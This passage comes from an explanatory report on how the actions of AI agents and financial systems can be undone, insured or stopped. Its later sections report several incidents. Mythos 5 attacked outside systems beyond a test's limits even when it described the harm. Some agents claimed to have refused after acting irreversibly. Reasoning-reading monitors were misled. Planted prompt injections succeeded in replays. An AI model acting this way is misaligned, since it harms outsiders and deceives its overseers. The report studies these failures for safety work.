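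The directive also protects netting, in which a system adds up what each bank owes and is owed, and settles only the difference. Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $95 million and C owes A $90 million. After netting, A pays $10 million, and B and C receive $5 million each. If a court cancelled A's payment to B, B would have to pay C $95 million on a day when it expected to receive $5 million, and it might then fail as well.

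This protection applies to the transfer and does not settle whether the recipient is entitled to keep the money. The directive's recitals preserve any legal claim to recovery or restitution, for example after fraud or a technical error, provided that the claim does not revoke the transfer or unwind the netting. A bank that sends €1 million twice by mistake therefore can't cancel the second transfer, but it can ask for the money back and sue if the recipient refuses. If the bank wins, the recipient returns the money in a new payment, and the second transfer remains final.

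Such a claim is worth little if the payer can't find the recipient or the recipient has no money. Anyone can see which Solana address received Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but the address doesn't show who owns it, and the recipient soon sold the tokens. The directive covers only designated systems whose participants have chosen the law of a member state. A public blockchain does not easily fit that description, so recipients have to rely on its technical design.

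### Finality on blockchains

A Bitcoin payment never becomes completely final. Computers called miners add blocks of transactions to a shared chain, about one every ten minutes, and the network accepts the longest chain. A payer with enough computing power could in principle produce a longer chain that leaves out a recent payment. The recipient therefore waits for several more blocks to follow the payment, which makes such a reversal less likely.

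Nakamoto calculated the probability that an attacker who is *n* blocks behind will eventually catch up. If the attacker's share of the computing power, *q*, is smaller than the honest miners' share, *p*, the probability is (*q*/*p*)ⁿ. For an attacker with 10% of the power who is five blocks behind, this is (1/9)⁵, or about one in 59,000.

The recipient's risk is higher because the attacker may have been producing blocks in secret while the recipient waited for five. Nakamoto estimated the number of secret blocks with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of random events when the average is known. The average here is 5 × *q*/*p*, or 0.56 blocks.

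| Attacker's secret blocks | Probability | Chance of catching up from there | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 0.0017% | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 31.9% | 0.015% | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 0.14% | 0.00012 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.00020 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 11.1% | 0.00025 |
| 5 | 0.025% | 100% | 0.00025 |
| 6 or more | 0.003% | 100% | 0.00003 |

The total is 0.00091, or about one in 1,100, which matches Nakamoto's table. A recipient who will accept a risk of one in 1,000 can therefore treat the payment as final after five further blocks, or about 50 minutes. Against an attacker with 30% of the power, the recipient would need 24 blocks, or about four hours.

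These figures are somewhat too low, because Nakamoto assumed that honest miners always take exactly the average time. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017) derived an exact formula, which gives 0.0018 in the same case. The recipient should therefore wait for a sixth block. None of this helps a user whose agent has paid the wrong person, since reversing the payment would take enormous computing power.

On Ethereum, finality depends on how much money an attacker would lose. Ethereum has validators instead of miners, and each validator locks up a stake in ether, the network's currency. The network divides time into epochs of about 6.4 minutes, and the first block of each epoch is a checkpoint. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, part of Ethereum's documentation, explains that validators vote for pairs of checkpoints. If a pair receives votes representing at least two-thirds of all staked ether, the later checkpoint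 becomes "justified" and the earlier one, already justified by a previous vote, becomes final. Chainstack, which runs blockchain nodes for customers, says this takes about two epochs, or roughly 13 minutes.

To reverse a final checkpoint, validators would have to finalise a conflicting one, which also needs two-thirds of the stake. Any two groups that large overlap by at least one-third of the stake, so validators holding at least that much must have voted for both checkpoints. The network punishes double voting by destroying the offenders' stakes, and the penalty rises with the number of validators who offend at about the same time. Edgington, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, puts the minimum loss at almost 13 million ether. This makes an ordinary payment irreversible in practice, although blockchain communities have on rare occasions agreed to override finality.

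### The Agentic Risk Standard

If transfers stay final, somebody has to pay for agents' mistakes, and at present it is usually the user. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "guarantee gap". Training and testing can make failure less likely, but "probability is not a guarantee", as Hua told Lichtenberg (2026) in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* A user who hands over money also wants to know what will happen if the agent fails anyway.

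The team proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which it published in April 2026 and revised in May. The standard sets rules for holding fees, pledging collateral and paying claims, and is not meant to improve the agent itself. The rules draw on practices from older industries, such as the performance bonds that building contractors buy and the margin that traders post with clearinghouses.

The rules depend on what the user could lose. If an agent is preparing a slide deck, the user risks only the fee, so the standard requires the fee to be held in escrow until someone has checked the work. If an agent is exchanging currency, it needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, and holding the fee in escrow does not protect that money. The standard therefore adds underwriting, in which a third party prices the risk and takes on the losses in return for a premium. The underwriter can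 also require the agent's provider to pledge collateral, which the provider forfeits after certain failures.

Hua, Peng and their co-authors illustrate these rules with one job. A user named Andy tells an assistant agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars by a deadline. The assistant offers a provider's agent a $0.50 fee, the provider's agent asks for $2, and both sign an agreement for $2. The assistant then locks that fee in escrow.

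| State of the job | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Underwriting review | The underwriter approves the job, for a premium of $0.20 and collateral of $1 |
| Premium pending | Andy pays the $0.20 |
| Collateral requested | The provider's agent locks up the $1 |
| Approval pending | The assistant approves the release of the $10, and so does either Andy or the underwriter |
| Releasable | The provider's agent receives the $10 |
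| Execution pending | The provider's agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt |
| Evaluation | An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement |
| Closed | The provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back |

If the exchange fails, Andy gets his $2 fee back. If the policy covers the failure, he can also claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider may forfeit its $1 collateral. If he lost the whole $10, the collateral would cover $1 and the underwriter would pay the other $9. At a premium of $0.20, the underwriter would break even if one job in 45 failed this way. The amounts are illustrative, since few people would pay $2.20 to exchange $10.

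Andy can refuse to pay the premium, and the provider can refuse to post collateral. The job then goes ahead only if Andy signs an override and accepts the whole risk. If the job ends before the $10 has moved, the provider gets its collateral back, and the agreement determines whether Andy gets his premium back.

The approval rule is useful because an underwriter with $9 at stake is less likely than a tired user to approve a bad request without reading it. The underwriter's signature can replace Andy's at that step, so the standard can add a careful reviewer without giving the user more to do.

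Insurance does not by itself reduce the loss. In the earlier worked example, acting at once was worth 4. The expected loss was 5, so a fair premium is also 5. An insured user ends up with 5 in the good case and −5 in the bad case, which still averages 4. If the insurer adds a fifth to the premium for costs and profit, the average falls to 3. In the same example, waiting for information and acting with an undo were each worth at least 8.

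For a user who is indifferent to risk, insurance is therefore a poor substitute for either. It is much more useful to someone who could not survive a loss of 50, and it may also reduce losses if the people who bear them can make the agent safer. The user's expected value does not include the benefit to recipients, who can spend what they receive without worrying about a reversal.

### A simulated underwriter

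Hua, Peng and their co-authors tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 separate jobs. The sums at stake had a median of about $55, but a few were very large. The probability of failure varied between jobs and averaged 15%, and a failure destroyed the whole sum. The simulated underwriter used two formulas:

collateral = *σ* × *M*

premium = *p* × (1 − *σ*) × *M* × (1 + *λ*)

Here *M* is the sum at stake, *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure, and *λ* is the loading, the extra charge for costs and profit. The share *σ* rises from near 0 to near 1 as the estimated risk increases. For a $100 job with a 20% risk and *σ* at 0.5, the provider posts $50. The underwriter's expected payout is 20% of the other $50, so the premium is $10 without loading and $12 with a loading of 0.2.

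Each user estimated the risk from a noisy record of 100 past jobs, and bought cover if the expected loss, adjusted for the user's attitude to risk, was larger than the premium. Providers could refuse to post collateral. If a provider refused, the user had a 50% chance of going ahead without cover, and otherwise the job was cancelled.

With accurate risk estimates and no loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61% compared with a market without underwriting. When the loading doubled the premium, users bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. The number of failures fell by 12% to 23% whatever the loading, which the researchers attribute to collateral requirements that stopped risky jobs from going ahead. Some of the jobs that providers and users abandoned would presumably have succeeded.

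The fall in losses overstates how much users gained, because the measure counts a covered user's loss as zero and leaves out the premium. If premiums are fairly priced, users as a group pay, on average, as much in premiums as the underwriter pays out in claims. Users' real savings come from the providers' collateral and from avoiding bad jobs.

The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no loading, $3,419 ahead with a loading of 0.1, and $9,431 ahead with a loading of 0.6. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that underwriters need to charge more than the fair premium. They are right, but the deficit was probably bad luck. A fair premium equals the expected payout, so the underwriter should break even on average, and a few large failures would be enough to cause a deficit that size.

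Errors in estimating risk had a much larger effect. When the underwriter missed every risk and raised no false alarms, its formula set the premium at zero. Users took the free cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. In simulations with many missed risks, user losses fell by as much as 91%. A scheme can therefore look popular and effective to its customers while it is going bankrupt.

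The simulation shows that the rules can work together, but it provides little evidence about real agents. The researchers chose the 15% failure rate for illustration, not to match real-world rates. They also assumed that failures are independent and that everyone learns the true outcome at the end. Three of the seven researchers work at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, or at Virtuals, which has its own protocol for agent commerce, so tests by outsiders would be especially useful.

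### Pricing mistakes without a record of claims

Hua, Peng and their co-authors see pricing risk as the main obstacle. Car insurers can draw on decades of claims, but few agents have been doing the same job for long. Suppose an agent has completed 300 similar jobs without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, so the fair premium for a $10,000 job might be anything from almost nothing to $100. The record also becomes much less useful when the developer replaces the model.

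Underwriters can get more data by studying what agents do as well as the claims that follow. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes "trace-economic underwriting", which uses records of agents' actions and ties cover to disclosure and monitoring. Near misses are probably far more common than claims, so these records could help underwriters recognise a dangerous agent earlier. They would help less with rare disasters, which may have no near misses on record.

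The same paper finds that full cover is easiest to provide for coding agents whose mistakes cost relatively little. Financial work needs either sublimits (caps on particular kinds of loss) or reinsurance, in which a second insurer takes part of the risk. This is awkward for the fourth view because version control already makes many coding mistakes reversible. Users most need insurance for final payments, but insurers also have the most reason to limit it there.

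Some losses are hard to value even when everyone agrees on what happened. Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, were worth up to $441,000 at quoted prices but only about $40,000 when sold. Under the standard, the underwriter pays the user's loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller, so it would need to know which figure was the loss.

A policy can avoid this argument by paying a fixed sum when a measurable event occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that such index payouts reduce the incentive to be careless, because the insured firm gets the same amount however large its loss. But they create basis risk, the possibility that the payout differs from the loss. A fixed payment of $100,000 would have been too much for Pash if the tokens were worth $40,000, and far too little if they were worth $441,000.

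### Failures that happen together

An insurer can predict its total losses fairly well if failures are independent. Suppose it covers 5,000 jobs of $100 each, and each has a 1% chance of total failure. It should expect about 50 failures, costing $5,000, and it would very rarely see more than 75. But if the agents doing these jobs all run on one model, a faulty update might make them all fail at once. If such an update has a 1% chance of happening and there are no other failures, the expected loss is still $5,000, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $500,000.

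*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* identifies shared model updates as a source of such claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that agents can also cause correlated failures by interacting, for example when they follow one another's behaviour or create feedback loops. A trading agent that sells because other agents are selling may be working as its developer intended.

Insurers can respond with sublimits, exclusions and reinsurance, or governments can agree to cover losses above a certain size. These measures make insurance possible, but sublimits and exclusions leave users with the least protection when the same failure affects them all. Public support was necessary in 1974, when, according to BIS, the turmoil after Herstatt's failure subsided only once the major central banks signalled that they would provide enough liquidity.

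The simulation could not test this problem because its jobs were independent. A more demanding version would make some failures happen together and measure how much capital the underwriter needed to survive them. The results might change considerably, since the premium would have to pay for capital that the underwriter rarely used.

### Losses that money cannot repair

Some harms have no agreed price. Hua, Peng and colleagues give defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm as examples, and say insurers would need measurable substitutes for them. Courts already award damages for such harms, so an insurer could agree to pay similar amounts, although no payment would make a leaked medical record private again.

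The injured person may also have no policy. The agreement in Andy's job binds Andy, the provider and the underwriter. But the PocketOS deletion also harmed the car-rental firms' customers. A policy that reimbursed Crane would have paid them nothing unless it also covered his liability to others. Insurance can cover that liability, but the underwriter would then have to estimate losses for people it had never heard of.

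### Whether insurance weakens care

People who have insurance may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* describes how providers may spend less on safety if an insurer pays for every failure, and how users may give agents more dangerous work. The paper concludes that providers must always bear some of the liability, because a fully insured provider has no financial reason to spend the socially efficient amount on safety.

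Suppose a provider could reduce the failure rate on a $1,000 job from 5% to 1% by spending $10 on additional checks. The checks would prevent $40 of expected losses, so they would be worth doing. But if an insurer bears the whole loss and charges every provider the same premium, the provider saves nothing by spending the $10. If the provider bears a share of each loss, the checks save it money once that share exceeds a quarter.

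Collateral is one way to give the provider such a share. In Andy's job, a total failure would cost the provider its $1 of collateral and its $2 fee, or 30% of the $10. The same share of the $1,000 job would be just large enough to make the checks worthwhile. An underwriter could require more collateral, but in the simulation higher requirements also discouraged providers from taking part.

Insurers can also charge careful providers less, which preserves the incentive without tying up as much collateral. But they must be able to tell careful providers from careless ones, and they have few claims to learn from so far. Coinsurance leaves the user with part of each loss, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* finds that it reduces moral hazard and the expected cost of claims. A company that wants to attract customers may prefer to absorb the loss itself, as American Express has offered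 to do for some agent errors.

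## Can irreversible actions be recognised in advance?

Three of the four views work only if someone or something identifies an irreversible action before the agent takes it. An agent has to calculate an impact penalty before it acts, a program has to save a copy before the data change, and a hold has to start before the payment leaves. Insurance requires less, because an underwriter needs to know roughly how often a kind of job goes wrong but not which action will cause the loss.

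Designers can avoid having to recognise irreversible actions in advance by holding every action for human approval, but then people stop reading the requests. Otherwise, either someone must label tools beforehand by whether their effects can be undone, or the agent must judge the consequences of its actions itself.

### Hints from tool makers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called a server offers tools for jobs such as reading files or sending messages. The server's maker can attach hints to each tool, including one that marks it as read-only and another that warns its changes may be destructive. Under the standard, developers of agents should not rely on hints from a source they don't trust.

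Many makers leave the hints out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) looked at 194 servers with at least one tool and found that 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none, which left 59% of the 2,766 tools unmarked. Hints that are present may be uninformative. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of 98,291 tools, found that 53% carried a "destructive" field that did not apply because another hint marked the tool as read-only. One large publisher accounted for much of this, but the share was still 26% without it.

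Finding destructive tools automatically is also hard. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people reviewed 40 software repositories and identified 319 of 1,519 tools as destructive. The researchers' extraction program had flagged only 54 of the 319. It missed 131 entirely and found the other 134 without recognising them as destructive. The same audit estimated that about nine in ten destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, so a tool that escapes notice will usually just run.

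### The Reversibility Classes study

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore published a more detailed alternative to these hints. They sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a rule for each.

| Class | What happens to the prior state | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore it exactly | Act, then tell the user |
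| R2, compensable | A known further action gets acceptably close, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires all three of the earlier conditions for exact restoration, so deleting a mailbox that only an administrator can recover belongs in R3.

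The class depends on the details of the call as well as on the tool. The classifying program starts with the class for the tool's broadest effect and chooses a lower one only if the call matches a narrower, safer form. It puts any tool it doesn't know in R4. The safer forms have to be defined carefully. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so the first word is not enough to classify it.

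With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the most severe class. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents call it.

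For the 481 tools where they could make the comparison, Waghmare and Sufi translated the makers' own hints into the five classes and checked them against the registry. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The class based on the hints was more severe than the registry's in 85 cases and less severe in 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the hints can't mark an action as compensable. In practice, the differences matter more when they change whether the agent stops to ask. If it asks before using any tool classed R2 or higher, following the hints would mean using 20 tools without asking that the registry puts at R2 or above, including 14 in R4. It would also mean asking about 41 tools that the registry puts below R2. The comparison doesn't show which classification is right, because the registry is also a draft.

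Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, left two unrated for lack of evidence, and gave 75 of the other 148 (51%) the same class as the registry. This figure is a poor measure of accuracy because Sufi helped to create the scheme and, for 139 of the ratings, approved batches of suggestions from an AI. The sample also included every tool in the rare R1 and R2 classes. If it had had the same mix of classes as the registry, the ratings would have agreed about 74% of the time.

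Most of the disagreements were in the three middle classes. The review matched the registry on 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had put in R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 in R1 to R3. Of the 31 tools in R1, it left one there and moved the other 30 to a more severe class. The reasons included different assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. It seems fairly easy to tell when a tool does nothing or has permanent effects, but much harder to tell when a change can be safely restored, which is the judgement that would let an agent act without asking.

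### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their scheme would have stopped an agent in time, using 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two sets of simulated tasks. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained planted instructions meant to trick it into working for an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of the successes to a particular action. They then counted how many of those 29 actions each rule would have paused, and how often it would have asked for approval in the 1,209 runs without an attack.

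| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause for anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule for only nine more approval points, but all 11 depend on how it treats visits to web pages. The read/write rule lets an agent fetch pages freely because fetching changes nothing. But a request can also carry information to whoever runs the site, so once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. In this test the list was empty. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attack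 actions, as many as the read/write rule.

This is a real advantage, since a leak is one of the hardest things to undo and this kind of leak looks like reading. But the other distinctions caught no additional dangerous actions in these runs, so the result is not evidence that five classes recognise dangerous actions better than two. A pause only gives someone the chance to refuse, and the replay could not test whether they would.

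### When restoring the old state does harm

An R1 label is a prediction that an undo will work later. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these predictions by making a change, sometimes letting a second person work on the result, and then undoing the change.

Restoring a saved copy of a file worked whenever nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. If a colleague had edited another paragraph since then, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work every time. A program that restored the copy only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work, but it also left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what, worked best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, it made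 no change and left the problem for a person to resolve.

In the database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed that row but returned the database to exactly its original state, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have counted the deletion as a perfect recovery. In the test of Git, a version-control system, a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved its own. The documented undo then removed the colleague's change from the project's latest version and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

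Some undo procedures failed even when nobody else was involved. The same Git undo restored the files after a merge but lost the record that a merge had been in progress, although the tool was listed as R1 in the registry. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text from a simple form but Safari could not, and none of the three could restore it from a richer editor. No single label for "close tab" would therefore be right in every case.

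Waghmare and Sufi chose a few small examples to look for weaknesses, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often. They show that a correct label can go out of date. An edit may be restorable when the agent makes it but not an hour later, once a colleague has started to build on it. A program should therefore check again for later work before it undoes anything.

### Searching for a way back

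*POLAR*, published in October 2026, describes a system that searches for an undo before it allows a call. An expert first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed and gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in it.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition currently holds and 0 if it does not.
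- A partial compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The program works backwards through the proposed calls, looks for a way to undo each one, and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent proposes to change a setting, which has an exact inverse scored at 1, and to make a booking that it can cancel for a fee. If *w* is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, the cancellation scores 0.81. The sequence therefore gets the same score, and the program allows it. With a loss of 0.2, the sequence would score 0.72 and the program would block it. Adding an email to a customer would lower the score to 0.

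This design lets anyone see which step caused a refusal. But the score is not the probability that a recovery would succeed. Ten undo steps that each score 0.95 also score 0.95 together, although a long recovery is more likely to fail than a short one. The program also never runs the undo, so it can't detect when the expert was wrong.

The researchers tested POLAR with six fairly small models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The other two, which had scored highest without POLAR, did worse with it, and one of them fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

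Even the gains may have little to do with the search for ways to undo changes. In one comparison on the airline tasks, the program accepted only exact inverses as ways to undo a change. The airline's tools have none, so it blocked almost every change. The model's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. On this evidence, blocking nearly every change worked as well as searching for ways to undo them, probably because a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that stopping most of them helps.

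A more basic limit is that recognising an action as irreversible doesn't settle whether the agent should take it. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which are hard to reverse but are also what many customers contact a shop to arrange. One model's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Blocking an action outright is a poor response when the user wants it. Asking the user would be better, but the researchers had no reliable results for the version of POLAR that asks.

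### What accurate labels would be worth

*Revisable by Design* (April 2026) uses a simpler scheme with four classes: actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for, and irreversible actions. The first, second and fourth correspond closely to R0, R1 and R4, but the scheme has no separate class for changes that only another person can reverse.

The paper considers users who change their minds while an agent is working, and its central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an agent has already booked an indoor dinner and the user now wants a barbecue, a better model can't erase the booking. The proposed program searches the agent's past actions for the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions. It goes back to just before that action, reverses or compensates for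 what it can, and replans the rest.

Across 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, divided among five methods, an AI judge scored this program's work at 3.07 out of 5 and work from a full restart at 3.17, a difference too small to be meaningful. The program discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 for a full restart. Continuing without going back discarded no steps but scored 2.78.

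These are useful savings, but the researchers used simulated tools that they had already labelled with the correct class. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of accurate labels but does not test whether anyone can produce them. Labelling errors would matter because the program checks an action for conflicts only if it is labelled compensable or irreversible. If someone had labelled an invitation email as exactly reversible, the program would not check it, and the guests might still turn up for the indoor dinner.

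### Do models recognise real consequences?

Labels work best for tools with a narrow purpose. An agent with a command line can do almost anything with that one tool, and a command's effect depends on which systems the command line is connected to. The PocketOS agent, for example, apparently guessed that its deletion would affect only a test copy. In such cases the model itself often has to recognise the possible consequences.

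*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with a game in which reading a record can close off an option. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once, but whatever it has read stays true, so it must avoid reading about the event it needs to change. DeepSeek Flash rarely made this mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini made it in a quarter to three-quarters of games. For the three newer models, a one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of the mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. The general reminder worked as well as notes that named what each record would lock. These models could evidently work out the consequence but often didn't until prompted. The rule is artificial, and a model will have seen far more warnings about deleting files than about reading records.

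Evidence from real systems is more worrying. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and then took harmful actions.

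Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from that run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence as real, but while working on the task it explained the evidence away or ignored it.

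Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. When the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the limits of the test stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from following its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

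*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports a similar gap between words and actions. During a test at the institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 had acted against people unconnected with the test. The model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

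In simulated replays, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 details indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these details, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But the details did not lower the rate of attack, and even with all 16, the model attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

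Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. This may be a real improvement, but the researchers noticed that the model more often suspected it was being tested. An agent that is careful because it thinks it is being watched may be less careful in real use.

A plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's investigation, but a long list of details failed to stop it in the institute's. The position of the warning may explain part of this difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had read, whereas the institute's details were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the test's limits made the model stop at once in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Zhang's reminders likewise worked best when they appeared at each record.

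These results come from exercises in which the model's job was to attack something, and such exercises normally use simulated targets. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But an agent can make a related mistake without attacking anything, if it wrongly assumes that the database it is working on is a test copy.

An agent's account of its actions can also mislead the people or programs monitoring it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

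### What this does to each view

This evidence weakens the first view most. That view relies on the agent to recognise a permanent consequence and hold back because of it, but Mythos 5 often failed to hold back even when it could describe the harm. Training may still help, since Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its newer models. Meanwhile, it would be safer to have a separate program calculate any penalty from the evidence, without using the agent's account of it.

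Under the second view, a program can avoid much of the problem for data that the user controls by saving a copy before every change, so it doesn't have to judge which changes are dangerous. The program still has to recognise when an action reaches outsiders, because a saved copy can't reverse that, and when someone else's work depends on the change it is about to undo.

Under the third view, any unclassified action can be held for approval, which is safe but tiresome. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, about 85% of the harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have paused for approval at least once. Reliable labels for common tools would reduce that share. The evidence on reminders suggests putting a warning immediately before the action instead of in the agent's general instructions.

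The fourth view requires only a rough judgement about the whole job. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the parties decide whether a job puts more than the fee at risk, which is usually easier than classifying each call as reversible or irreversible. They can still get it wrong. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, and few people would have thought to insure that job against the loss of a production database.

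## Can anyone intervene in time? Evidence from smart-contract exploits

Recognising a harmful action helps only if somebody has the time and power to stop or reverse it. Thefts from smart contracts are a good test of whether anyone does. A smart contract runs as written even when its programmer has made a mistake, and a theft is usually complete before anyone can respond. The losses are public and measured in money, so we can see how much people recovered and how long it took.

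### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Members bought its tokens with ether and used them to vote on investments. When the token sale ended in May 2016, the fund held about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million. On 17 June, an attacker used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether into a second fund with the same rules.

Those rules happened to prevent the attacker, who now controlled the ether, from spending it right away. The second fund could not pay anything out for its first 27 days, while it was open to new members, and after that any payment needed a proposal and at least two weeks of debate.

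Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether, but abandoned this plan when researchers found it would expose the network to a flooding attack. They then proposed a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that works only if the people running its software adopt it. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which members could withdraw their money at the original price. This included the stolen ether and the rest, most of which volunteers had moved to safety before other thieves could take it.

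The stolen ether had never left the second fund, so the developers could use the fork to move it without rewinding the blockchain or cancelling anyone else's transactions. This was probably as important as the extra time. If the attacker had sold the ether to thousands of buyers, the community could have returned it only by taking it from people who had paid for it.

In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favoured the fork, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Opponents argued that a blockchain is worth little if a majority can rewrite it whenever the cause seems good enough. The fork returned the members' money on the new chain, but it split the community. Some opponents kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

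### Parity

On 6 November 2017, someone using the name devops199 destroyed a shared program, written by the company Parity, that 587 digital wallets depended on. The user said it was an accident. Nobody stole anything, but the wallets' owners could no longer move the roughly 514,000 ether inside, then worth about $150 million.

The ether could not go anywhere, so a fork could have released it at any time by restoring the missing program, without taking money from anyone. In April 2018, a Parity employee formally proposed one. In another informal vote, holders of about 55% of the participating ether opposed it and about 39% supported it. The developers never adopted the proposal, and the ether is still stuck.

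Supporters could point out that restoring the money was easier to justify than it had been for The DAO, because the owners were known and nobody else had a claim to it. Opponents worried that restoration might split the network again and set a precedent for correcting the mistakes of well-connected companies. Parity made some of the most widely used Ethereum software, which added to the worry about favoritism.

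A delay therefore isn't enough if the people with the power to intervene can't agree. Parity, the case in which nobody recovered anything, is also a closer match than The DAO for many mistakes by AI agents, because it was an accident rather than a theft.

### The Arbitrum freeze

Some newer networks give a small group the power to act in an emergency without general agreement. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council that can change the network's core contracts immediately if nine members sign.

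The council used this power after a theft from Kelp DAO, which issues a token called rsETH. On 18 April 2026, attackers took rsETH worth about $292 million through a bridge, a program that moves tokens between blockchains. The theft left the lending service Aave with up to $230 million in bad debt, according to The Defiant. The attackers held part of the proceeds as ether at an address on Arbitrum.

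The council's own report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how it froze this ether:

1. Arbitrum contributors prepared the transactions, and council members checked and signed them.
2. The transactions temporarily replaced the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The new version could send a transaction as if the exploiter had authorised it.
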